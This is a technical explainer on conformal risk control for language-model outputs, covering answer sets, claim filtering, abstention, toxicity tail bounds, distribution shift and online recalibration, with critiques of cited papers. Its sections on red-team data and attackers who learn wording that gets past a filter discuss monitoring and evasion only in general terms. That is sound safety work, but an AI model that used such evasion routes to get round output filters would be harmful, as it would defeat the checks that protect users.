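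The acceptance rules were fairly crude. An X-ray report was acceptable if an automatic labeler assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. A news summary needed a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 against a human summary, which it could reach even with a wrong name or figure. The company would have no automatic rule for its customer-service replies, so reviewers might have to judge up to 20 answers to each of 1,000 queries. A customer would then receive several answers without knowing which is acceptable.

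### When no sample is correct

If none of the 20 draws is acceptable, no choice of thresholds can help, and the method of Quach and colleagues may certify nothing. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates in advance which risk limits cannot be met. Its method draws K answers to each of n calibration queries and divides the number of queries with no acceptable answer by n + 1. The result, α_l, is the estimated lowest attainable risk level.

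Suppose 20 draws per query produce no acceptable answer for 80 of the company's 1,000 queries. Then α_l = 80/1,001, or about 8.0%, and the method cannot meet a 5% limit. For a limit α above α_l, the method keeps every sampled answer whose confidence score is above a threshold set by conformal risk control. The guarantee is in expectation, meaning the chance that the set for the next query has no acceptable answer is at most α.

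Li and colleagues state this guarantee for every α of at least α_l, which is slightly too broad. The conformal rule adds one imaginary failure, so α must be at least 81/1,001. A larger gap in the argument is that conformal risk control requires a safe setting, and returning all 20 samples is not one. Suppose the true share of queries without an acceptable sample is 10.2% and α = 10%. About 40% of calibration sets would contain few enough failures for the limit to be judged attainable, although no threshold meets it. The excess risk is small with large calibration sets, and the experiments used 2,000 examples by default.

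Those experiments covered six question-answering data sets and five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Coverage usually fell short of the target when α was below α_l, and was close to or above it otherwise. Drawing more answers lowered α_l, but each additional draw lowered it by less.

*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses a sounder check, an exact binomial upper bound on the share of queries without an acceptable sample. With 80 failures in 1,000 queries, the 95% bound is 9.6%, so the check passes for a limit of 10% but not 9%. The method uses the smallest number of draws that passes, and abstains from the whole task if none does. It then removes uncertain answers with a conformal threshold, so that at most a share β of the sets that contained an acceptable answer lose it.

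They claim that the total risk is at most α + β − αβ with probability at least 1 − δ. This does not follow from the two steps, because the conformal threshold guarantees β only on average over calibration sets. With α = 5% and β = 10%, the claimed limit is 14.5%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, the measured risk was 13.2% ± 1.6 percentage points. If the 1.6 points are a standard deviation across splits, roughly a fifth of the splits exceeded the limit, although some of that spread is noise in the test data.

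*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) shows how low the upper limit on coverage can be. The method rewords each question five times, draws ten answers to each version, and groups the 50 answers by meaning. A question is *matchable* if one of the groups matches the reference answer. Coverage cannot exceed the share of matchable questions.

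Coverage exactly equaled the share of matchable questions in 16 of 18 combinations of model and data set, and only two combinations reached the 90% target. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, coverage for Qwen3-8B was 36.7%. The models tested are small, and current frontier models probably know many more of the answers. Within the Qwen3 family, however, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters raised the overall share of matchable questions only from 61% to 66%.

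Azizi's remedy is to predict from the question alone whether it is matchable, and to calibrate only on questions that pass this screen. Let ρ be the share of questions passing the screen that are not matchable. Coverage among questions that pass is then guaranteed to be between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. With α = 10% and ρ = 20%, it is between 70% and 80%, so the guarantee is weak unless the screen is accurate. In the experiments, coverage averaged 74% among the questions that passed and 65% overall.

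Another detector examines the sampled answers and adds an "abstain" label to the set when the correct answer seems to be missing from them. If abstaining counts as success whenever the answer is missing, coverage rises to 92%. But the detector abstains on 46% of questions, and in about 43% of those cases the samples include the answer.

### Removing doubtful claims

A customer usually wants one answer rather than a set of them. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) make the model's single answer less specific until it is likely to be correct. They split the answer into separate claims, give each a confidence score, and delete those that score too low.

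Suppose a customer asks about returning a laptop, and the chatbot's answer contains five claims:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| You can return it within 30 days | 0.96 | Yes |
| You need the receipt | 0.88 | Yes |
| Return shipping is free | 0.74 | No |
| The refund goes to your original card | 0.61 | Yes |
| The refund arrives within two days | 0.35 | No |

If the chatbot keeps only claims that score above a threshold t, the answer's critical value is the lowest t that removes all its errors. Here that is 0.74, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. This threshold also removes the correct claim about the card.

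The company's reviewers check every claim in 1,000 calibration answers, which gives 1,000 critical values. As in conformal prediction, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of them. The guarantee is

P( every remaining claim in the next answer is correct ) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability also averages over calibration sets. If no two critical values are equal, the probability is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so for α = 10% it lies between 90.0% and 90.1%.

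With plausible thresholds, the laptop answer would fare as follows:

| Limit α | Rank of the critical value | Threshold | Claims kept | Free of false claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 701st | 0.70 | 3 | No |
| 20% | 801st | 0.80 | 2 | Yes |
| 10% | 901st | 0.90 | 1 | Yes |
| 1% | 991st | 0.97 | 0 | Yes |

The answer in the last row is empty, so it contains no false claims and counts as a success under the guarantee. The proof depends on this, because when an answer's most confident claim is false, the only safe version is the empty one. But a chatbot that deleted every claim from every answer would also satisfy the guarantee, at any α. The upper limit on the probability doesn't prevent heavy deletion either, since many of the 90% of answers without a false claim may be empty or nearly so.

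### How much text survives

The guarantee is hard to meet because one false claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If each of five claims is independently correct 90% of the time, the whole answer is correct only 59% of the time. If the scores carried no information, the company would have to cut such answers to a single claim to reach 90%.

Mohri and Hashimoto filtered claims out of answers from GPT-4, a model that is now long outdated. The share of answers with no false claims rose from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions, and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. They report that most of the claims remained after filtering at these levels.

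A much smaller share of claims survived in a test on medical questions. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, applied a 90% guarantee to answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. 24% of claims remained with one of Mohri and Hashimoto's scores, which is based on how often a claim recurs in other samples. An optimized combination of four scores raised this to 39%. So few claims remained because the scores were only weakly related to whether a claim was true.

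Their other remedy is to weaken the guarantee when the answer would otherwise lose too much. For the question "How often is a shingles vaccine required?", a 90% guarantee removed nearly all of the text, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The method aims to keep at least 70% of the claims by choosing a level for each question, which it reports to the user. The reported levels are calibrated. Among answers with a stated probability between 70% and 80%, the share without a false claim matches the average stated probability. This also holds within groups of questions that the user specifies in advance. The levels in the medical experiment ranged from 50% to 85%, so many users would have read a nearly complete answer with a substantial chance of containing an error.

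Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors that deletion creates. If the chatbot keeps "you can return it within 30 days" but deletes "unless you have opened the box", the remaining claim misleads the customer. In a mathematical argument, a later step may make no sense once an earlier one is gone. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore uses a graph of which claims depend on which, and keeps a claim only together with the claims that support it. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that this method assumes the true dependencies are known, which they may not be in practice.

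All these guarantees hold in expectation. A company that calibrates once and wants a high-probability guarantee can use a sentence-level method from Quach and colleagues, which applies Learn then Test to the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, all the selected sentences are correct for at least a fraction 1 − α of queries.

### Declining to answer

The chatbot can also withhold the whole answer when it is unsure. Two different error rates then matter, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose the company tries two abstention rules on 1,000 queries:

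| | Answers given | Wrong answers | Wrong and answered | Wrong given answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rule | 900 | 80 | 8% | 8.9% |
| Strict rule | 200 | 80 | 8% | 40% |

Both rules meet a 10% limit on the share of queries that get a wrong answer, but an answer given under the strict rule has a 40% chance of being wrong. The share of all queries answered wrongly suits a company that pays a fixed cost for every wrong answer. A customer deciding whether to trust an answer is better served by the error rate among the answers given.

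The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is much easier to control than the share of its answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold never adds wrong answers, so the first loss is monotone and conformal risk control applies. According to Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, an earlier abstention method by Yadkori and colleagues limits this first rate. The second rate can rise when a higher threshold removes a correct answer, which is the selective-classification problem from the previous section.

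Xu and colleagues aim at the second rate. They first choose a share a of queries to answer and set the uncertainty threshold at the corresponding quantile of the calibration scores. They then use conformal prediction on the correct calibration answers alone to obtain a lower bound q on the share of correct answers that pass the threshold. If c of the n calibration answers are correct, Bayes' rule gives their bound:

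P( correct | answered ) ≥ q·(c/n) / (a + 1/(n + 1)).

Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, the company wants to answer 60% of queries, and 540 of the 601 answers that pass are correct. Then q = 540/701 = 0.770 and the bound is 0.897. The observed share is 540/601 = 0.899, so the bound leaves almost no room for sampling error.

Xu and colleagues describe the bound as a finite-sample guarantee, but they derive it by treating the calibration accuracy c/n as if it were the model's true accuracy. They also choose q after seeing where the threshold falls among the calibration scores.

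An exact binomial test avoids both problems. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the answered queries are independent draws from the population of queries the chatbot would answer. With 61 wrong answers in 601, the error rate is at most 12.4% with 95% confidence. Fixed-sequence testing extends the test to a list of thresholds.

The main practical contribution of Xu and colleagues is a better uncertainty score, which measures how strongly the parts of the network thought to store facts change the model's internal representation as it writes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rated a randomly chosen correct answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the best of eight other scores. However, it was the only score in this comparison trained on labeled answers. Across six data sets, when these small models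 could leave questions unanswered, 75% of the answers they gave were correct on average, the highest figure of any score tested.

### Filtering by harm

For some queries the company cares less about correctness than about avoiding a few very offensive replies. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a cheap machine score to limit the tail of the harm that people would perceive. Calibration works as follows:

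1. Sample several answers to each calibration prompt, and have people rate the harm of every one.
2. For a threshold λ, keep the answers with a machine score below λ. The loss for the prompt is the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none remains.
3. Compute an upper bound on the chosen risk, such as the CVaR, for each λ.
4. Deploy the largest λ for which the bound is at most α at that threshold and at every lower one.

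In deployment, the chatbot samples answers until one has a machine score below the threshold. Because the loss is the worst rating among the answers kept, the company may choose any of them. If no answer passes within the number of samples used in calibration, the chatbot has to decline, because further sampling would produce answers to prompts that calibration counted as harmless refusals.

The guarantee doesn't require the machine score to agree with people, as it would if a machine judge replaced human reviewers. A score that agrees poorly with them leads to a lower threshold, and so to more samples and refusals.

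The introduction of the paper promises a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem for the main method holds only in the limit as n grows. The upper bound is

R⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + z·σ̂(λ)/√n,

where R̂(λ) is the risk measured on the sample, σ̂(λ) an estimate of its variability, and z = 1.645 for δ = 0.05. It is the normal approximation from the section on average loss, adapted to weighted averages of quantiles.

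This approximation can fail badly in the tail. In the earlier example, the loss is 1 on 0.3% of prompts and very close to 0.08 on the rest, so the CVaR at β = 0.95 is 0.135. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the upper bound is below 0.135 whenever the sample contains at most one prompt with loss 1. That happens for about 20% of calibration sets, four times what δ = 0.05 permits.

Chen and colleagues also describe two versions with finite-sample guarantees, one based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality and the other on Berk-Jones bands. The Berk-Jones version is tighter, so it is the better choice for a company that needs a proven limit.

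The experiment compared all three methods on 10,000 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, with 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B. All three kept the CVaR within its limit, and the normal approximation needed the fewest samples per accepted answer. Calibration used 6,000 prompts, and each CVaR estimate covered at least the worst 10% of them. Each estimate therefore drew on at least 600 prompts, which should be enough for the approximation to work well.

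The "human" ratings came from the toxicity classifier Detoxify, not from people, and the "machine" scores came from a copy of Detoxify that Chen and colleagues deliberately retrained on a biased sample. The experiment shows how the method performs when the two scores disagree, and that closer agreement reduces the number of samples needed. It doesn't show that human readers would find the replies acceptable. Collecting real ratings would also be expensive, since 1,000 prompts with 32 answers each would require 32,000 ratings.

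### Averages that hide hard prompts

Most of these guarantees average over all prompts. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2.5% of the 800 easy queries in every 1,000 and on 40% of the 200 hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 10%, but a customer with a hard question has little protection. Cherian and colleagues found this problem in practice. Filtered answers were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data.

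No useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual prompt without further assumptions, because the calibration set contains almost no information about any one prompt. A method can guarantee coverage for each of several groups, however. If the company can identify the hard queries in advance, it can calibrate them separately. With 200 hard calibration queries and α = 10%, it would use the 181st smallest critical value from those queries alone. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) provides this kind of guarantee for claim filtering.

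Difficulty often varies gradually, and groups can overlap. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, March 2026) introduced a threshold that adapts to the prompt. The chatbot samples several answers, and a second model, the verifier, scores each one, giving better answers lower scores. The critical value of a calibration prompt is the lowest score among its correct answers. Any threshold at or above that value keeps at least one correct answer.

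The method then fits a curve that predicts a high quantile of the critical value from features of the prompt, such as the average verifier score of its samples. For α = 10%, the fit penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so about 90% of critical values lie on or below the curve. The fit also includes the new prompt, with a trial critical value s. The threshold is the largest s that does not exceed the curve fitted with that s. Thresholds are stricter for easy prompts than for hard ones.

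Let f be any nonnegative weighting of prompts that is a linear combination of the chosen features. The theorem states that

E[ f(X)·1{the set for X contains a correct answer} ] / E[ f(X) ] ≥ 1 − α.

If the features indicate which group a prompt belongs to, the guarantee holds for each group. If the only feature is a constant, it holds on average over all prompts, as usual. With a continuous measure of difficulty, it covers certain weighted averages, but not every range of difficulty separately. In all these cases, the guarantee holds in expectation over calibration sets.

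In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty and a 90% target, a single threshold covered 90.2% of prompts overall but only 57.4% at the worst level. The adaptive threshold covered 90.3% overall and 88.7% at the worst level, with slightly smaller sets.

The results on real questions were less impressive. On TriviaQA with an 80% target, the basic version covered only 76.2% of questions, and its coverage in the worse of two groups was 65.4%, almost the same as with a single threshold. This is probably because the basic version discards every answer drawn after the best-scoring one, a shortcut that the theorem doesn't cover. A version that kept the full set and used a stricter target reached 80.1% overall and 76.3% in the worse group. A learned threshold without the conformal correction did about as well, with 79.6% and 76.3%, so most of the improvement came from adapting the threshold.

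On school arithmetic problems, coverage in the hardest of five groups rose from 79.9% to 88.5%, still well below the 95% target. The theorem did not guarantee coverage within the individual groups, because the features were smooth functions of difficulty.

Ye and colleagues prove a high-probability guarantee for the stricter version, but only for the average over all prompts. The guarantee also requires the distribution of critical values for a given prompt to be smooth, so it is not distribution-free. Even an adaptive threshold cannot raise a group's coverage above the share of its questions that have a correct answer among the samples. If 30% of hard questions have none, coverage on hard questions cannot exceed 70%.

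Guarantees for smaller groups are also less dependable after a single calibration. If only 20 of the company's calibration queries are in Spanish, the threshold for Spanish at α = 10% is the 19th smallest critical value. With no ties among the critical values, the true failure rate for Spanish queries then averages 9.5% across calibration sets, but it has a 7% chance of exceeding 20% for any one set.

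## Deployment data that differ from the calibration data

The guarantees so far assume that the company's future queries resemble its 1,000 calibration queries, and that the chatbot and the correct answers stay the same. Four kinds of change can break these assumptions.

| Change | Example | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of queries changes | A faulty product leads to more refund disputes | Calibration and future queries come from one distribution |
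| The right answer changes | The return period falls from 30 days to 14 | The same answer to the same query keeps the same loss |
| Users adapt to the system | Customers learn which wording gets past the filter | The distribution of queries doesn't depend on the chosen configuration |
| The system is updated | The provider replaces the underlying model | The configuration in use is the one the company calibrated |

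The old scores remain fully usable only if the distribution of the loss for any given query stays the same. A change in the distribution of queries alone is called *covariate shift*.

### Importance weights

Suppose 800 of the calibration queries are routine and 200 are refund disputes. The prompt fails on 20 routine queries and 40 disputes, or 6% overall. If disputes then grow to half of all queries and the failure rate for each kind stays the same, the overall rate becomes 0.5 × 2.5% + 0.5 × 20% = 11.25%, which is above the 10% limit.

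The *importance weight* w(x) of a query is how many times as common it is in deployment as in calibration. Here it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for routine queries and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for disputes. The weighted average loss is (20 × 0.625 + 40 × 2.5)/1,000 = 11.25%, which matches the average loss for the deployment mix. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², these 1,000 queries give about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones.

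The company rarely knows the weights, but it can estimate them without scoring any new answers. It trains a classifier to tell old queries from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a query probability p of being new, the query's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). For free text, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from embeddings, numerical representations that place prompts with similar meanings close together. The paper warns that the estimates can become highly unbalanced when the shift is large. A query with p = 0.999 gets a weight of 999, so a handful of such queries can determine the result. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of queries that are missing from the calibration set.

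### Prompt Risk Control under covariate shift

Zollo and colleagues extended Prompt Risk Control to users who have scored examples from a similar source and only unscored examples from their own. A hospital might have another hospital's clinical notes with good summaries, but only the notes from its own wards. For each prompt, the algorithm has five steps:

1. **Estimate the weights.** Train a classifier and compute an interval for the weight of every query, so that all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ_w. Use the midpoint, ŵ(x), as the estimate.
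2. **Resample the scored data.** Keep each scored example with probability ŵ(x)/b, where b is at least as large as the largest estimated weight.
3. **Bound the loss distribution.** Compute a Kolmogorov-Smirnov or Berk-Jones band from the examples that remain, with failure probability δ.
4. **Allow for errors in the weights.** Let ε be the width of the widest interval, which must be below 1. Lower the band on the cumulative distribution function by ε/(1 − ε), and replace negative values with 0.
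5. **Compute the risk.** Use the lowered band to bound the median, the CVaR or another risk.

The result holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w. In the example with disputes, b is 2.5, so the company would keep every dispute and a quarter of the routine queries, leaving 200 of each. On average n/b examples remain, so if the largest weight were 50, only about 20 of the 1,000 would remain.

Step 4 loosens the bound especially in the tail. If ε is 0.1, the band falls by 0.11, and the bound assigns the maximum loss to at least 11% of queries. The bound on the CVaR at β = 0.95 is then 1, regardless of the scores.

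The intervals in step 1 also require the densities of old and new queries to be smooth, so the guarantee is not fully distribution-free. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) show why some such assumption may be hard to avoid. They consider a system that must answer at least a share β of queries, with at most a share α of its answers wrong. If the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both properties for every possible shift, even with unlimited data. Almost no free-text query occurs twice, so the user can learn little from a sample about the weight of any one query unless similar queries have similar weights.

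Certification becomes possible if the user divides queries into groups in advance and the shift changes only the sizes of the groups, as in the example with disputes, but it can still be very hard to achieve. Of 1,024 simulated settings, Liu and colleagues could certify a policy in 583 with exact weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. Neither version certified an unacceptable policy. The procedure certified nothing when they moved from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to questions about news stories.

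### The red-team experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested their algorithm on an Anthropic red-team data set, a collection of prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. They had 38,961 unscored samples from this set and 40,000 scored samples from a data set of ordinary chatbot queries. They used about 10% of the data to train the classifier. For a single system prompt chosen beforehand, they bounded the median toxicity using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov band with δ = δ_w = 0.05, which gives a joint confidence of 90%.

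| | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Bound that ignores the shift | 0.00078 |
| Bound that corrects for the shift | 0.01541 |
| Measured on held-out red-team queries | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was too low by about 6%. The corrected bound held, but it was about 19 times the measured value. The paper reports only this result, so the experiment doesn't show how often either bound would fail.

How useful such a loose bound is depends on the limit. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, so 0.015 is still low, and a company with a limit of 0.025 could certify the prompt. With a limit of 0.01, it would have to reject the prompt, although the measured median is less than a tenth of that limit. The factor of 19 may also overstate the loss of precision. The corrected bound on the median is a higher quantile of the resampled scores, and when most scores are close to 0, moving up a few ranks can make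 the score many times larger.

Using the median is a bigger weakness. The median can be 0.015 even if 49% of replies have maximum toxicity, and those high scores are the danger with hostile queries. The algorithm can also bound higher quantiles, but the correction in step 4 then has a much larger effect.

Scoring a few of the new replies is often a better use of effort than correcting for the shift. With 100 scored replies to red-team queries, the company could say with 90% confidence that the median is at most the 57th smallest score, without using weights or assuming smoothness. Correcting for the shift makes most sense when nobody can score the new replies, because reviewers are too expensive or the material is too objectionable.

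### Attacks that the red team did not try

Even a tight bound would apply only to the population from which the red-team queries are a random sample, which is roughly what the same people would write under the same instructions. Real attackers instead look for queries that work against the current system, then share and repeat them.

Suppose the company shows that at most 2% of red-team attacks succeed, but 10% of real attacks use a technique that no red-teamer tried. The overall success rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%. If every attacker adopts the new technique, the rate could reach 100%. Importance weights cannot correct for this, because the company has no scored examples of the technique to weight more heavily.

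Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution that is easy to anticipate would not be adversarial. They also doubt that a useful bound is possible for an arbitrary shift without data from the new distribution. A defensible claim would therefore name the data set, when it was collected and which systems were attacked.

### Weighted conformal risk control

Conformal risk control can also use importance weights. For a new query x, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the smallest threshold λ for which

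( Σ w(Xᵢ)·Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)·B ) / ( Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x) ) ≤ α.

If the weights are correct, the expected loss on the next query is at most α. The proof is the same as before, except that each of the n + 1 queries is the new one with probability proportional to its weight. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

The threshold now depends on the query. In the example with disputes, the calibration weights add up to 1,000. The weighted total loss must be at most 99.4 when the new query is routine and at most 97.8 when it is a dispute. For a query with a weight above 111, no threshold qualifies even if every calibration loss is 0, so the filter passes the query to an employee. Passing it on is sensible because the calibration set contains very few queries of that kind.

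The guarantee assumes known weights. In 2022 the same paper left the effect of estimating them to later research.

### Bounds for an arbitrary change

If the company cannot describe the change, it can try to bound the resulting increase in risk using the size of the change. The *total-variation distance* measures this size as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the example, disputes go from 20% to 50% of queries, so the distance is 0.3.

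Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the ordinary conformal rule satisfies

E[ Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ] ≤ α + B·Σ TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁),

where TV(Zᵢ, Zₙ₊₁) is the distance between the distributions of calibration example i and the next example. Because the distances add up over all n examples, this bound quickly becomes useless, and more calibration data makes it worse.

When the calibration queries are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler argument gives a much tighter bound. The threshold doesn't depend on the next query, so changing that query's distribution changes the expected loss by at most B times the distance between the old and new distributions. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove a bound that also covers calibration queries from different distributions. For independent data with equal weights, their bound adds about twice the average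 distance. The table uses n = 1,000, α = 0.10 and B = 1.

| Distance | Sum of distances | Farinhas and colleagues, equal weights | One calibration distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.1002 | 0.1001 |
| 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.102 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 300.1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A loss cannot exceed 1, so the sum of distances is uninformative even when only one query in 1,000 is of a new kind. In the example with disputes, the risk rose by about 5 percentage points, but even the tightest bound allows a rise of 30. The company also usually doesn't know the distance.

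Farinhas and colleagues reduce the extra term by giving less weight to calibration examples that are probably less like the next one. For data that arrive over time, they multiply an example's weight by 0.99 for each step back in time, so an example from 69 steps ago counts about half as much as a new one. In a simulated stream with two abrupt changes and a 20% limit on missed labels, the ordinary rule missed 24.6% of labels on average and the weighted rule missed 19.6%. Under gradual drift, the averages were 22.5% and 18.2%. The weighted rule met the limit in both tests, but its proven bound still includes the unknown distances.

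### Updating the threshold after every answer

An online method corrects the threshold as scores come in, without trying to model the change. For the company's filter, a simple rule is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ·(Lₜ − α),

where γ is the step size. With γ = 0.02 and α = 0.10, a complete failure raises the threshold by 0.018, and a perfect answer lowers it by 0.002. If the company never lets the threshold fall below 0, adding up the changes over T queries gives

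average loss ≤ α + (λ_{T+1} − λ₁) / (γT).

At λ = 1 the filter withholds every answer, so the threshold never rises above 1 + γ. If the threshold starts at 0.30, the average loss over 10,000 queries is therefore at most 0.10 + 0.72/200 = 0.1036. This bound holds for every sequence of losses, even if the queries, the right answers, the users and the model all change. But someone has to score every answer that reaches a customer, and do so before the next update.

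The guarantee limits the average loss over the whole sequence but not the expected loss on the next query, which conformal risk control does limit when its assumptions hold. For example, a complete failure on every tenth query gives an average loss of 0.10, even though anyone who knows the pattern can predict each failure. Failures can also come in bursts. If an attack begins when the threshold is at 0.30, up to 39 answers in a row can fail completely before the filter withholds everything.

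### What similarity weights add to online updates

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tests a method that combines online updates with importance weights. Before an answer is scored, the method predicts an upper limit on its risk score, with a target of at most 10% of scores exceeding their limits. A high limit can trigger a human review. The method gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, relies more on recent prompts when none are similar, and adjusts the quantile level after each score.

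The online update alone provably keeps the long-run share of exceeded limits close to 10%, whatever the weights are. The weights can affect only the method's short-run behavior and how high the limits are. The table shows the share of exceeded limits in the first 150 prompts after a change. The toxicity scores are for text from GPT-2, a very old model.

| Method | Simulated streams | Toxicity of GPT-2 text |
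|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit from the first segment | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without online updates | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| PromptShift-CRC without similarity weights | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| Online updates with a short window of recent prompts | 8.8% | 10.0% |

The online updates were the method's most important component. Removing them more than doubled the share on the simulated streams, while removing the similarity weights made almost no difference. DtACI, an existing method that combines several step sizes, matched or outperformed PromptShift-CRC in most settings. The drift-aware method had the practical advantage of avoiding the worst choice of window. The shortest window worked best on the simulated streams and the longest on the toxicity data, which a user would not know in advance.

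Opoku and Banahene suggest that similarity weights help so little because embeddings group prompts by topic, and topic is a weak predictor of risk. Concentrating weight on a few similar prompts also leaves less data for estimating a high quantile. Their measure of how far a prompt is from earlier ones did not reliably predict which prompts would exceed their limits. On the toxicity data, the most unusual prompts did so less often than the rest.

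### Controlling the worst losses against an adversary

The online rule above controls the average loss. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* controls the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst 1 − β fraction of losses. It replaces the loss Lₜ in the update with ρ + max(Lₜ − ρ, 0)/(1 − β), as Yeh and colleagues did for conformal risk control, but adjusts ρ after each round toward the value that would have worked best so far instead of fixing it in advance. The CVaR of the T losses is then at most α + C/√T for some constant C, even if an adversary sees each threshold before choosing the loss. For the average loss, the excess over α shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T.

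The experiment filtered replies from Llama 3.2-3B to prompts from a toxicity data set, with α = 0.10 and β = 0.85. In two of its three versions, the selection shifted toward more toxic replies, either gradually or in sudden jumps. The CVaR stayed close to 0.10 in all three. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples was so strict that it rejected many acceptable replies and kept the CVaR far below the limit. The "human" scores came from the Detoxify classifier, as in the earlier work on tail risk by Chen and colleagues.

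The proven bound is much weaker than these results. With β = 0.85 and the experiment's step size, the proof guarantees only that the CVaR is at most about 0.26 after 10,000 rounds. The bound also applies only to the whole history. A CVaR of 0.10 over 10,000 replies allows 150 complete failures if all the other replies are harmless, and all 150 could happen on the same day.

### When users respond to the threshold

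Online updates react to users who adapt, but only after the failures have occurred. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, try to keep every threshold safe from the start. They treat the distribution of examples as a function of the threshold in use. The company would begin with the filter withholding everything, collect data, and relax the filter in stages. At each stage it may move from the current threshold λₜ to a lower one, λ, only if

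R̂ₜ(λ) + c + τ·(λₜ − λ) ≤ α.

Here R̂ₜ(λ) is the average loss that λ would have produced on the latest data, c is a margin for sampling error, and τ is an upper bound on how much the users' response can raise the risk per unit of change in the threshold. With α = 0.10, c = 0.04 and τ = 0.2, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 requires an average loss of at most 0.04. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold along the way keeps the risk at or below α.

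This method requires the user to choose τ from knowledge of the problem, because it cannot be determined from the data. Using τ assumes that small changes in the threshold cause only small changes in the losses. That may be reasonable for credit decisions, which Li and colleagues used as their test case. It is less plausible for a chatbot if one customer finds a trick that works only below a threshold of 0.55 and posts it online.

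### When to recalibrate

The company should recalibrate before it deploys any change to the model, prompt, temperature or filter. Importance weights can't correct for these changes, because the new system can have a different loss on the same query. The company can reuse its 1,000 queries if they still represent current traffic and nobody used them to develop the update. Reviewers then score the new system's answers, and a single fixed prompt passes the exact test with at most 84 failures.

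When the right answers change, reviewers need to rescore only the affected queries, but they must rescore all of them, including those the chatbot previously did well on.

Each recalibration adds another chance of certifying an unacceptable system. With twelve monthly tests at δ = 0.05, the chance of doing so at least once in the year could be as high as 60%. The company can keep this chance to at most 5% by testing at δ/12 each month, which lowers the cutoff from 84 failures to 75.

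Some changes, including some updates by a provider, come without notice. To detect them, the company can have reviewers score a random sample of live answers and reverse the bet from the section on sequential tests. The gambler now bets that the risk has risen above α, and each score multiplies her capital by 1 + ν(Lₜ − α). While the risk stays at or below α = 0.10, her capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the failure rate is 15% from the start of the test and the stake is well chosen, her capital typically reaches 20 after about 245 scored answers. At a 20% failure rate, it takes about 70.

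Detection takes much longer if the change comes after months of good performance, because the bettor has lost most of her capital by then. The company can start a new test each month at δ/12, which raises the target capital from 20 to 240. Detecting a failure rate of 20% then takes about 125 answers. An alarm is a reason to return to an earlier configuration or send queries to employees until the company recalibrates.
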